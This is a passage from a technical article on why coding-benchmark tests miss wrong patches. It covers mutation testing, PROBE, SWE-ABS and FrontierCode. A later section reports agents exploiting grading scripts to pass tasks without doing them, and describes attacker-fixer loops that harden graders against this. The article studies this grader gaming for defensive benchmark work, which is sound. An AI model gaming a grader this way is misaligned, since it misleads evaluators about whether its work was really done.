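A stub improves the check on the base code, but it doesn't help the model that chose `to_boolean`. To help the model, the task has to state the names that the tests use. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) includes an interface field for tasks that add or change public functions or classes. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the field gives the function's name (`fetch_google_book`), its file, its input (an ISBN) and what it returns.

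Builders can automate this too. Badertdinov and colleagues use a model to list the names and signatures that the tests call. *SWE-Bench++* adds a hint when the tests depend on a detail that the issue doesn't request, and it treats a broken build as one sign of this. It correctly decided whether a hint was needed on 94.6% of 243 tasks that senior reviewers had labelled.

The hints reveal part of the design. A model given a function's name, location and inputs no longer has to decide how to divide up the work, which may be a large part of adding a feature. Stating names also doesn't strengthen weak tests. If the shipping task tells the model to define `FREE_FROM`, the correct fix will probably pass, but so will a wrong fix that defines the constant and still charges shipping on an order of 50.

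### Rebuilding environments and repeating runs

A missing library can produce the same error message as a missing feature. Liang and colleagues describe a task in which a test still failed after an agent's patch because Python could not find the `contextvars` module. They classed this as an environment fault. But the issue was about broken imports from Python's standard library, which includes `contextvars` in current versions, so the unfixed bug might have produced the same message. Someone has to check whether the missing name comes from the reference patch or from outside the project.

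Building a fresh environment for every task removes faults left over from other versions, but Liang and colleagues estimate that this would have taken about 30.8 terabytes of storage for all their candidates. They instead shared one environment among versions of a project from the same three months, which took 639 gigabytes. A version may need a library that changed during those months, so they built a separate environment if the shared one failed.

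Compiled projects also need a rebuild after each patch. Otherwise the tests may run the old program, and a correct fix will seem to have no effect. Badertdinov and colleagues have their setup agent add explicit rebuild commands for C and C++. Compiling and testing take up most of *SWE-Bench++*'s pipeline time, which averages about 67 minutes per task. The pipeline produced working environments and readable logs for only about 10% of candidates in C, C++ and C#, compared with 41% in Python.

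Detecting random results requires repeated runs, and Badertdinov and colleagues run each candidate three times. *Multi-SWE-bench* also runs fewer tests at once, because some Java and C tests became unstable when too many threads ran together. Repeating runs multiplies the amount of computation, and it can't detect error2pass, because a missing function causes the same error every time.

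## Putting small errors into the correct fix to see whether the tests notice

A test that fails on the base code for the right reason has caught one wrong program, but a model could submit many others. Mutation testing is an easy way to produce more wrong programs. Testers put a small deliberate error into the correct code and run the tests again. Each altered copy is called a mutant.

In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman trace mutation testing to a paper Richard Lipton wrote as a student in 1971. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward made the main argument for it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978): tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

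### Calculating a mutation score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the tests on the correct code and make sure that they all pass.
2. Choose some mutation operators, which are rules for making an edit, such as "replace *and* with *or*" or "delete a statement".
3. Apply one operator at one place in the code to make each mutant.
4. Run the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have rejected the mutant (the literature says "killed"). Otherwise the mutant survives.
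5. Examine the survivors. Some expose a missing test. Others are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so no test can reject them.

The mutation score is the share of rejectable mutants that the tests did reject:

mutation score = mutants rejected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

In the shipping example, the correct fix gives free shipping on orders of 50 or more. Changing the comparison or changing the 50 by one produces five mutants. The table shows whether each one passes the developer's three tests and the extra test at 49.

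| Mutant | 60 gives 0 | 20 gives 5 | 50 gives 0 | 49 gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free above 50 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Free at exactly 50 | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| Free from 51 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Free from 49 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Free above 49 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last mutant is equivalent to the correct fix because order totals are whole numbers. That leaves four mutants that a test could reject. The developer's three tests reject three of them, for a score of 75%. The test at 49 rejects the fourth and raises the score to 100%. A tester who missed the equivalent mutant would calculate 60% and 80% instead, and might waste time looking for a test to reject it.

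The score also depends on which edits the tester makes. "Free above 50" and "free from 51" are the same rule for whole numbers, so the table lists one mistake twice. If the tester counts it once, the developer's tests score 67%.

"Free above 50" is also the base code, so running the tests only on the base code covers one row of this table and one of many possible mutants. In a real task, the bug is rarely a single edit away from the fix, but the base code is still the fixed program with the whole patch undone. A tester could also undo only half of the patch.

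The test at 49 also rejects the wrong fix that gives free shipping from 40, even though no edit in the table produces it. This is the kind of bonus DeMillo and colleagues had in mind. But the odd fix that charges shipping again from 61 upwards passes all four tests, despite their perfect score, because none of these edits adds a second condition.

### Why small errors might be enough

Nobody can try every possible error, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, which a few small edits would fix. The coupling effect is that tests that catch all the simple errors will also catch the complex ones.

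*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) argues by elimination from the first assumption, that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The tester lists all the programs close to the original, then finds test inputs on which the original gives only right outputs and every listed program that behaves differently gives at least one wrong output. None of those alternatives can be the correct program, so the original must be. The coupling effect shortens the list to programs that are one edit away.

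Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some decision tables, which are very simple programs made of rules that each match a pattern of yes/no conditions to some actions. If no two rules have the same actions, and a few other requirements are met, tests that reject every mutant with one changed entry also reject every other table with the same conditions and actions. The result fails if rules can share the same actions. They give two different tables with four conditions that agree on eight of the sixteen possible inputs, and those eight inputs are enough to reject all the one-entry mutants.

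For ordinary programs, the coupling effect is a claim about what usually happens. Jia and Harman describe experiments by Jeff Offutt on small programs, in which tests that rejected the single-edit mutants also rejected over 99% of mutants with two or three edits. However, these experiments compared artificial errors only with other artificial errors.

The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to apply to benchmarks. Budd starts with a program that may be wrong and looks for the correct one close to it. A benchmark starts with a fix that is assumed to be correct, and its mutants represent the wrong patches that models might submit. Those patches may be very different from the reference patch. For example, GenProg deleted whole features, and CodeStory's SymPy patch skipped the check that the developers repaired.

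### Whether rejecting mutants predicts catching real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested whether mutants resemble real bugs, using 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by a single test, which the program's developers had added or strengthened to expose the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite with the new or strengthened test should also reject more mutants.

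The better test rejected more mutants for 73% of the bugs. This is partly because a test that runs new lines of code will reject mutants in those lines whatever else it checks. So Just and colleagues looked separately at the 258 pairs in which the better test ran no additional statements. It still rejected more mutants in 153 of them (59%), though usually only a few more.

They then went through the 95 bugs that had no matching mutant. A better version of an existing operator would have helped with 25 of them. In one of these, the programmer had called the wrong one of two similar library functions, which searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. Another 7 bugs needed a new operator. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63, so roughly one in six of all the real bugs studied had no counterpart among mechanical edits.

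Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that this study had not controlled for test suite size. A suite with more tests rejects more mutants and finds more bugs, so the two numbers rise together even if they are otherwise barely related. When they compared suites of equal size on real bugs in C and Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and bugs found became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, and the rest added noise to the score.

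The same study found that the highest-scoring suites caught significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size. Both results can hold because the difference between scores of 70% and 75% may mean very little, while working through the surviving mutants until few are left does improve the tests. So for a benchmark, the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26.09% for one set of checks, which becomes 41.38% if the calculation leaves out mutants in code the tests never run. Its tool also counts a mutant as rejected if the test run times out, and other studies may not.

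Evidence from industry supports using survivors as a guide. Petrović, Ivanković and Fraser (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer survivors over time. Their analysis of code changes that had introduced serious bugs also suggests that mutation testing would have reported survivors in those changes, and that tests written to reject the survivors could have prevented the bugs.

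### Why no program can find every equivalent mutant

"Free above 49" is easy to recognise as equivalent. But no program can recognise every equivalent mutant, and an artificial shipping rule shows why.

Suppose a shipping rule runs any program H for as many steps as the order total, then charges 0 if H has finished and 5 if it hasn't. A mutant of this rule charges 1 instead of 0. If H never finishes, both versions always charge 5, so the mutant is equivalent. If H finishes, the two versions charge different amounts for any large enough order. A tool that could always identify equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so no such tool can exist.

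Budd and colleagues reach the same limit by supposing that an automatic method could always produce tests that reject every non-equivalent mutant. Running those tests on a mutant and on the original would then show whether the two are equivalent.

Tools can still find many equivalent mutants. Compilers often rewrite programs to run faster without changing their behaviour, and Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, used the same kinds of rewriting to recognise some equivalent mutants. Researchers now try language models too, as in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). An unnoticed equivalent mutant lowers the score, while a real error mislabelled as equivalent raises it and hides a missing test.

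Some studies can leave equivalent mutants in. Just and colleagues did so because they compared pairs of test suites on the same mutants, and an equivalent mutant survives both suites.

### PROBE: mutating the reference patches of SWE-bench Verified

*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Its system, PROBE, which was called STING in an earlier version of the paper, looks for surviving mutants of each reference patch and uses them to write new tests.

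PROBE edits only the patched region. If the reference patch changes lines inside a function, the region is that whole function. If it changes several functions, each is a separate region. For changes outside any function, PROBE edits only the changed lines.

The edits come from two sources. A set of 32 fixed operators, adapted from three existing Python tools, makes one change at a time, such as replacing a condition with "false" or swapping "more than" for "at least". PROBE tries each operator ten times per patch at randomly chosen places. In addition, a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes ten altered versions for each task. Its prompt contains the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and asks for a plausible but slightly incorrect implementation that is likely to pass those tests. Unlike the operators, the model can change several things together, for instance a condition and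 the value returned when it holds. (SWE-ABS, a separate project, has models write wrong fixes for a similar purpose.)

Three filters then remove edits that are unlikely to matter. The first drops duplicates and changes to comments, formatting or log messages. The second drops edits that a language model judges equivalent to the original code. The third drops edits that only rename or move code, or that touch code outside the files and places changed by the reference patch. PROBE runs the existing tests on the remaining edits and ignores any run that times out or hits an environment fault.

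At least one altered version survived on 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. The fixed operators, which are what ordinary mutation testing uses, produced 209 survivors on 50 tasks (10%), and the model produced 1,915 on 380 tasks. The model's prompt included the tests and asked for code that would get past them, so the 77% measures how often a deliberate search succeeds rather than how often an ordinary wrong patch would pass.

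More than half the survivors from each source changed a condition. Replacing a condition with "false" accounted for 55 of the 209 operator-made survivors, which suggests that many tests never enter the branch the condition controls.

Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks by hand to see why the tests had missed the change. In 43 tasks the tests tried too few kinds of input, in 15 they skipped part of the code that the fix had changed, and in 13 they had weak assertions. One of the tasks with weak assertions involved Django, a Python framework for building websites. The fix made Django's tool for splitting a long list into pages return page objects instead of plain lists, but the test converted each result to a list before checking it, so it passed with either type. In the remaining 6 tasks the tests ran in a clean environment and missed errors that depend on existing settings,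 such as a leftover database password.

### From a surviving mutant to a new test

For each survivor, GPT-5-mini compares the altered code with the reference patch and writes tests that should tell them apart. PROBE keeps a new test only if it meets three conditions:

1. It passes on the reference patch.
2. It fails on at least one surviving mutant.
3. It passes on rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave identically, for example with different variable names or a different kind of loop. A language model must also judge that the test checks behaviour and not a detail of the implementation.

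The first two conditions apply the fail-to-pass rule with a surviving mutant in place of the base code. The third is meant to prevent false rejects.

One Django task was to change the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping before it reads an address, so the reference patch changed both functions. A coding agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, which left `urlize()` written for the old format. Trae's patch still passed every test, because the developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`.

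PROBE altered the logic of `urlize()` in the reference patch, and the altered version passed every test too, which showed that the tests were missing a check. The model then wrote a test that sends text through both functions and checks the final link. This test passes on the reference patch. It fails on Trae's patch, even though PROBE didn't use that patch to write it, because Trae's mistake breaks the same behaviour as PROBE's different alteration.

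The model wrote 1,316 candidate tests for 236 tasks, and 1,014 tests for 211 tasks remained after validation. On those 211 tasks, the existing tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patched region. Adding the new tests raised the average to 51.6%, which still leaves nearly half of the lines unrun.

Li and colleagues then regraded patches from ten leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Every agent's score fell. The smallest drop was 4.2 percentage points, from 79.2% to 75.0% for two agents, and the largest was 9.0 points, from 75.2% to 66.2% for one agent. These drops equal about 5% and 12% of the patches that had previously passed. The top four places stayed the same, but Atlassian's agent dropped from joint fifth to eighth and Warp's rose from eighth to joint fifth.

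The new tests rejected 329 patches that had passed before. Tests based on the model's edits rejected 317 of them, and only tests based on the fixed operators rejected the other 12. Tests aimed at small errors near the reference patch thus also caught mistakes that agents had made independently of PROBE, which is some evidence for the coupling effect on a modern benchmark.

Chance had little effect on these results. Three complete runs of the pipeline each produced between 973 and 1,042 tests, with average falls of 6.2 to 7.1 points. But PROBE doesn't find everything. UTBoost, a rival system that uses agents' own patches to look for weak tests, rejected 129 of the same agents' patches, and only 14 of those were among the 329 that PROBE rejected.

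### Whether a survivor always shows a gap

Some survivors are equivalent mutants that the filters missed. In PROBE's results, 211 tasks (42% of the benchmark) have a new test that passes on the reference patch and fails on a survivor, so the two must behave differently. Another 174 tasks have survivors but no test confirming a difference in behavior. Some of those survivors may be equivalent. For others, the model may have failed to write a usable test or classified the altered code as a valid alternative, a possibility it was instructed to consider.

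Leftover equivalent mutants would inflate the 77%, which seems at odds with Li and colleagues' suggestion that they would mostly make the analysis more conservative. The falls in the agents' scores are less vulnerable to this problem, because a test can't reject a mutant that behaves exactly like the reference patch, and PROBE keeps only tests that reject something.

Small programming exercises allow a cleaner check that surviving mutants are wrong. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model also writes mutants meant to pass a basic set of tests. The experiment then runs those that pass on a separate, much stronger test suite, and counts a mutant as a success only if it fails there. SWE-bench has no second suite, so PROBE has to write its own tests to confirm this.

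A mutant can also behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong. Suppose the shop's program records a refund as a negative order. The reference patch happens to charge 5 for shipping on it, and a mutant charges 0. The issue never mentioned refunds, so neither version is wrong for this task, and the mutant survives because nobody had a reason to test that case.

A new test that requires a fee of 5 on refunds would pass on the reference patch and fail on the mutant. It would also pass on every rewritten version of the reference patch, since they all charge 5 as well. Only the language model's judgement could keep the test out of the benchmark. If the test were included, it would reject correct patches that lack this incidental detail of the developers' code.

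Li and colleagues checked for this problem by examining 66 of the 329 rejected patches. They concluded that all 66 were wrong, although they also call one rejection ambiguous. This is reassuring, but a sample of 66 could easily miss an unfair rejection rate of a few per cent, and one bad test can reject patches from several agents.

Google's developers similarly complained about mutants that weren't worth a test. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), they at first judged only 15% of the reported mutants to be productive, and tests for the rest would have made the test suite harder to maintain without improving it. Over six years, Google raised the share to 89% by reporting at most one mutant per line, only in changed lines that the tests already ran, and by suppressing kinds of mutants that developers had found useless.

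PROBE would depend on the reference patch even with a perfect filter. If Django's developers had also forgotten to update `urlize()`, that function would have been outside the patched region, and PROBE would not have altered it. PROBE would also have discarded a test of the final link, because the test would have failed on the reference patch.

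## Plausible wrong fixes written on purpose to pass the tests

A mechanical edit breaks one detail of a correct fix. Programmers who get a fix wrong have usually misread the request or stopped once the reported case worked. Their code is coherent, and it may differ from the correct fix in several places.

In the shipping example, suppose a programmer thinks an order ships free if any single item costs 50 or more, and writes code that compares the price of the most expensive item with 50. If each of the four test orders contains only one item, this code passes all four tests, but it wrongly charges shipping on an order of two items at 30 each. The same four tests had a perfect mutation score. Changing a comparison or a number in the correct fix could not produce this mistake, because the correct fix doesn't look at item prices.

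Coding agents make mistakes like this. In Django's administration pages, a "Save as new" button copies an existing record. The button appeared only for users with permission to change records, and the correct fix was to require permission to add them instead. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch that required both permissions. It passed Django's tests because none of them covered a user who could add records but not change them.

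SWE-ABS uses a language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, to find such gaps and write tests that close them. Like PROBE, it has the model write wrong fixes that pass the existing tests. It also writes tests for code that no existing test runs, and it loosens tests that seem too strict.

### Stage one: testing the lines that never ran

The first stage has four steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests.
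2. It reviews its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines of code related to the patch.
4. The model writes more tests for any related lines that its tests have not run.

The second step is meant to prevent false rejects. One task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, was to correct a misleading error message about missing columns. The model's first test for a related message required an exact sentence. The loosened test checks only that the message contains a few key words, such as "expected" and "found", and the names of the columns. A patch with different wording can now pass, but only if it uses those key words.

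The third step uses program slicing. It starts from the lines that the patch changed, then works forwards to lines that use the values set there and backwards to lines that set the values used there. If the shipping patch changes the line that sets the fee, the slice includes a later line that adds the fee to the bill and an earlier line that adds up the order. To keep the analysis fast, SWE-ABS analyzes only the function or class that the patch changed, so it can miss a fault in another file that calls the patched function.

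### Stage two: writing wrong fixes that pass

A test can run a line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for wrong behaviour that the tests accept. The model works in a copy of the project that contains the reference patch. It is told to change the program's behaviour in a way relevant to the issue, keep the developers' tests passing, and explain why the result is wrong. It may not simply reformat or reorganise the code. It writes at most two of these wrong versions, called mutants, per task.

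Another Astropy task was to make the program read a type of data file whether its commands were in uppercase or lowercase. These files mark a missing value with the word "NO". The reference patch accepts the word in any mix of uppercase and lowercase. The model's mutant, which a hurried programmer could easily have written, accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The developers' tests included only the first two, so they missed the error.

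SWE-ABS then takes three votes from language models on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch, and the majority decides. SWE-ABS discards irrelevant mutants and runs the stage-one tests on the rest.

| Majority vote | Passes every test | Fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour as the reference patch | No action | False reject: loosen the test |
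| Different behaviour | False accept: add a test | No action |

Let *P* be the set of relevant mutants and *T* the set of tests from stage one. The two kinds of discrepancy are then

false rejects = {*p* ∈ *P* : *p* is equivalent to the reference patch and fails at least one test in *T*}

false accepts = {*p* ∈ *P* : *p* is not equivalent to the reference patch and passes every test in *T*}.

For a false reject, the model rewrites the tests responsible so that both the mutant and the reference patch pass. For a false accept, it adds a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails. The final suite is *T* with the strict tests replaced by their looser versions and the new tests added.

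In the shipping example, the mutant that checks only the most expensive item would lead to a new test with two items at 30 each. If a test at 49.50 rejected the equivalent "more than 49" mutant, the model would have to rewrite that test.

Yu and colleagues' main example is a Django task about database passwords. The issue asked Django to pass the password to PostgreSQL's command-line program in a new way, through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The developers' test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard. SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password, and all 25 patches failed it.

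The 25 patches lack the reference patch's conversion, but that may not make them wrong. Passwords are usually stored as text, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numbers. A reviewer could reasonably say that the patches resolved the issue as described, and that the new test enforces a precaution the developers happened to take.

### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). A task counts as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one of its patches, and 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%) were strengthened. The earlier system UTBoost strengthened 10 tasks and rejected 105 patches.

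The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. The agent previously in second place took the lead with 65.40%. Scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. All 30 agents changed position, but their original scores were so close that even small drops could change the ranking. UTBoost's tests lowered scores by only 0.70 points on average and still moved 24 agents.

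SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark, on which the best agent scored 45.89%, but its tests were no stronger than those of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-ABS strengthened 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%), and scores on those 150 tasks fell by an average of 16.46 points. The strengthening rates for the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues chose the 150 tasks from those that at least one agent had passed. On SWE-bench Verified they used every task, including any that no agent had passed, which could not count as strengthened. The rate on SWE-Bench Pro varied by programming language, from 49 of 65 Python tasks to 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks.

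Two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches to see what the agents had got wrong. They classed 47 as logic errors, such as the patch that demanded both permissions, and 35 as incomplete fixes. One incomplete fix was for a SymPy bug that kept turning a customised version of the permutation class back into the standard one. The agent corrected only some of the code that creates permutations. Of the other 18, 7 used the wrong type of value, 6 mishandled boundary cases such as empty input, 1 was off by one, and 4 had other faults. Only 7 of the 100 were off-by-one or boundary errors, which mechanical edits can easily imitate.

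These categories are imprecise. In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Yu and colleagues give a different breakdown of 100 rejected patches: 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors. The slides report agreement of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In both versions, at least three-quarters of the patches had faulty logic or were incomplete. Neither version has a category for correct patches that the tests rejected, so neither can be used to estimate how common those are.

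Yu and colleagues also measured what each part of SWE-ABS contributed:

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First set of generated tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With tests for related lines that had not run | 198 | 11.30 |
| With tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

The mutants added 53 tasks, while the tests for unrun lines added only 8. This fits the idea that many wrong patches run the right lines but compute the wrong result. But the largest contribution came from giving a capable model the reference patch and asking it to write broader tests. Those first tests strengthened 19 times as many tasks as UTBoost did, so most of SWE-ABS's lead over UTBoost did not come from deliberately wrong fixes.

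The whole process cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, or roughly $1,250 for the benchmark.

### Letting a model decide what counts as wrong

All of these results depend on the language model correctly identifying wrong fixes. If it labels a valid alternative fix as wrong, SWE-ABS adds a test that rejects correct work and unfairly lowers the scores.

Yu and colleagues checked the voting by labelling 100 random mutants themselves, and the votes matched their labels on 98. That is encouraging, but the labels recorded only whether each mutant was equivalent to the reference patch, and a mutant can differ from the patch without being wrong, as with the shop's refunds. The 98% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 were equivalent. Most probably weren't, because the model had been told to write wrong fixes. If 95 weren't, a judge that always answered "not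 equivalent" would score 95%.

Taking three votes may also help less than it seems. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe the voters as three independent models, but report using GPT-5 by default at every stage. If the votes came from three runs of GPT-5, they would share the blind spots of the model that also wrote the mutants.

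The check for false rejects has a different weakness. The model is asked to write wrong fixes, so it produces equivalent mutants only by accident, and these tend to be near-copies of the reference patch. In one case from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model described a change to how grid lines work, but its code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. Such a mutant passes every test that the reference patch passes, so finding an over-strict test requires a correct solution that is implemented differently.

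Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found over-strict tests in 53 (10.6%). One of these tasks came from the Python testing tool pytest, which crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The reference patch displays these values safely and cuts them off at 42 characters. The issue did not require that limit, and pytest's default is 240. But a new test required the output to fit within 42 characters, so a correct patch that used the default would fail.

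The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating their main results. When they excluded the tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041, and scores fell by an average of 11.22 points. About 23% of rejections therefore came from the 11% of tasks whose tests they had corrected by hand. The lower figures are safer because they don't depend on those corrections, though the corrected tests may be fair.

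Even the lower figures are accurate only if the inspection caught every over-strict test, and the inspectors had built the system themselves. The 10.6% is also a share of tasks, and nobody measured the share of correct patches that the new tests reject, which is what leaderboard readers would want to know.

The results vary with the model and method used. GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened 31 of 50 sampled tasks, but scores fell by an average of 19.40 points with GPT-5 and 15.93 with GLM-4.7. PROBE lowered scores by about half as much as SWE-ABS, probably because SWE-ABS both found some bugs that PROBE missed and kept some unfair tests that PROBE would have thrown out.

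### FrontierCode: the task's author writes the wrong fix

Somebody who knows the project can write the wrong fix instead. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu and colleagues built its first version with more than 20 open-source maintainers. It has 150 tasks from 36 projects, and the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each.

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a patch, which is a higher standard than whether the patch works. Each task has a list of criteria, and a patch scores zero if it fails any of those marked as blockers. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are ordinary tests, and others are based on the project's style checks, the size of the patch, the agent's own tests, or a language model's review of the code.

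Before a task can enter the benchmark, its author has to write a "hack report" with two extra solutions. For the first, the author imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it passes, the criteria have a gap. The second is a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Devin also looks for ways to pass without doing the work. For the shipping task, the lazy solution might be the code that checks the most expensive item, and the valid alternative might use "more than 49".

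The author then writes four more solutions, meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. When points depend on quality as well as tests, two working solutions can get different scores, so the author has to check that the better one scores higher. A grader based only on tests doesn't need this step, since a solution either passes or fails.

Finally, an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task. Researchers also solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

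An author who maintains the project can judge a patch by what the project needs, without treating every difference from the reference patch as a mistake. This should make errors like the 42-character limit easier to avoid. But the same author writes both the criteria and the lazy solution, and may overlook the same case in both. The work is also slow. At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, while SWE-ABS needed about 154 hours of computing for 500 tasks, plus the time people spent inspecting its tests.

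FrontierCode can also reject patches that behave correctly. One task is to write a function that prints a C++ program's warnings and to use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same, so no test of the output could detect the difference. The patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings. This seems fair for a benchmark about maintainable code.

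Lu and colleagues first report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later in the same post, they report 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications would include false rejects as well as false accepts. The two figures would match only by coincidence, so at least one description is probably imprecise. Cognition made the measurement in-house from agents' runs on the tasks and has not published the tasks, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

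Later versions changed the grading. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that find the solution online, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. A hack report wouldn't reveal this copying, because a copied solution can meet every criterion. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the newest version has stricter requirements and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Since the tasks and the standards changed together, the lower score doesn't show how much stricter the grading has become.

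### Loops that attack and repair the grader

An agent can also pass without writing a fix, by exploiting a weakness in the grading scripts or the environment. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* therefore recommends running each task before release with an agent told to cheat. Its author, a Terminal-Bench reviewer, automated this check for every task proposed to that benchmark.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added automatic repairs. Their method gives three roles to language models:

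1. An attacker tries to pass the task without doing it.
2. If the attacker succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to reject that submission.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.

The attacker then tries again on the repaired grader. The loop ends when the attacker runs out of ideas or after ten rounds.

On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, attacks based on publicly known weaknesses succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. However, the final grader also rejected every honest attempt. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which kept passing even after the fixer blocked a standard way of submitting answers, because it didn't submit its answers that way. After a model relaxed the excessive repairs, the grader accepted 98% of honest attempts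 by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% by Claude Opus 4.7, and it still rejected all the attacks.

The experiment on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks used a model as the solver. After the repairs, attacks by a stronger model with no hints succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. The success rate of attacks based on known weaknesses fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. A repair is kept if the solver passes just once, which proves that one honest solution still works but gives little evidence about the others.

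Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use stricter checks in a later version of the loop, described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first move the grader into a separate environment that agents can't modify. They then accept a repair only if a review finds that it doesn't change what the task requires, all the stored honest solutions still pass, and a solver with no hints can still complete the task.

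On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, these steps cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%. Honest success rates changed by at most about two percentage points for all three models that Zeng and colleagues tested. These models were stronger than the one that made the repairs, so benchmark builders may be able to defend against agents stronger than their own. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, its attacks still succeeded 63.1% of the time, down from 99.3%.

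The checks on honest solutions let more attacks succeed, but they also let more honest attempts pass. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler method that collects up to 15 attacks and then makes a single repair. With the checks, Opus 5's attacks without hints succeeded 24.5% of the time and its honest attempts passed 93.8% of the time. Without the checks, those rates fell to 18.6% and 83.0%.

A repair can also block a recorded shortcut but leave the same hidden information available elsewhere, as Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They now replay the old shortcut after each repair, run new agents on the task, and examine every pass. In three case studies, no new attempt reached the hidden information after the final repair, and every pass was judged legitimate. If no agent passes legitimately after a repair, they do not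 approve the task for reuse, since the repair may have made it impossible.

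## How many patches accepted from coding agents were wrong

Several research teams have counted the wrong patches among those that coding agents submitted and SWE-bench accepted. Every task had already gone through the fail-to-pass procedure, so its tests did reject the base code. The teams' estimates still range from under 8% of accepted patches to nearly a third, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted as wrong.

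### Reading the patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches from SWE-agent running GPT-4, which was then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Logs confirmed that each patch had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
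|---|---|---|
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 | 6.0% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.7% |

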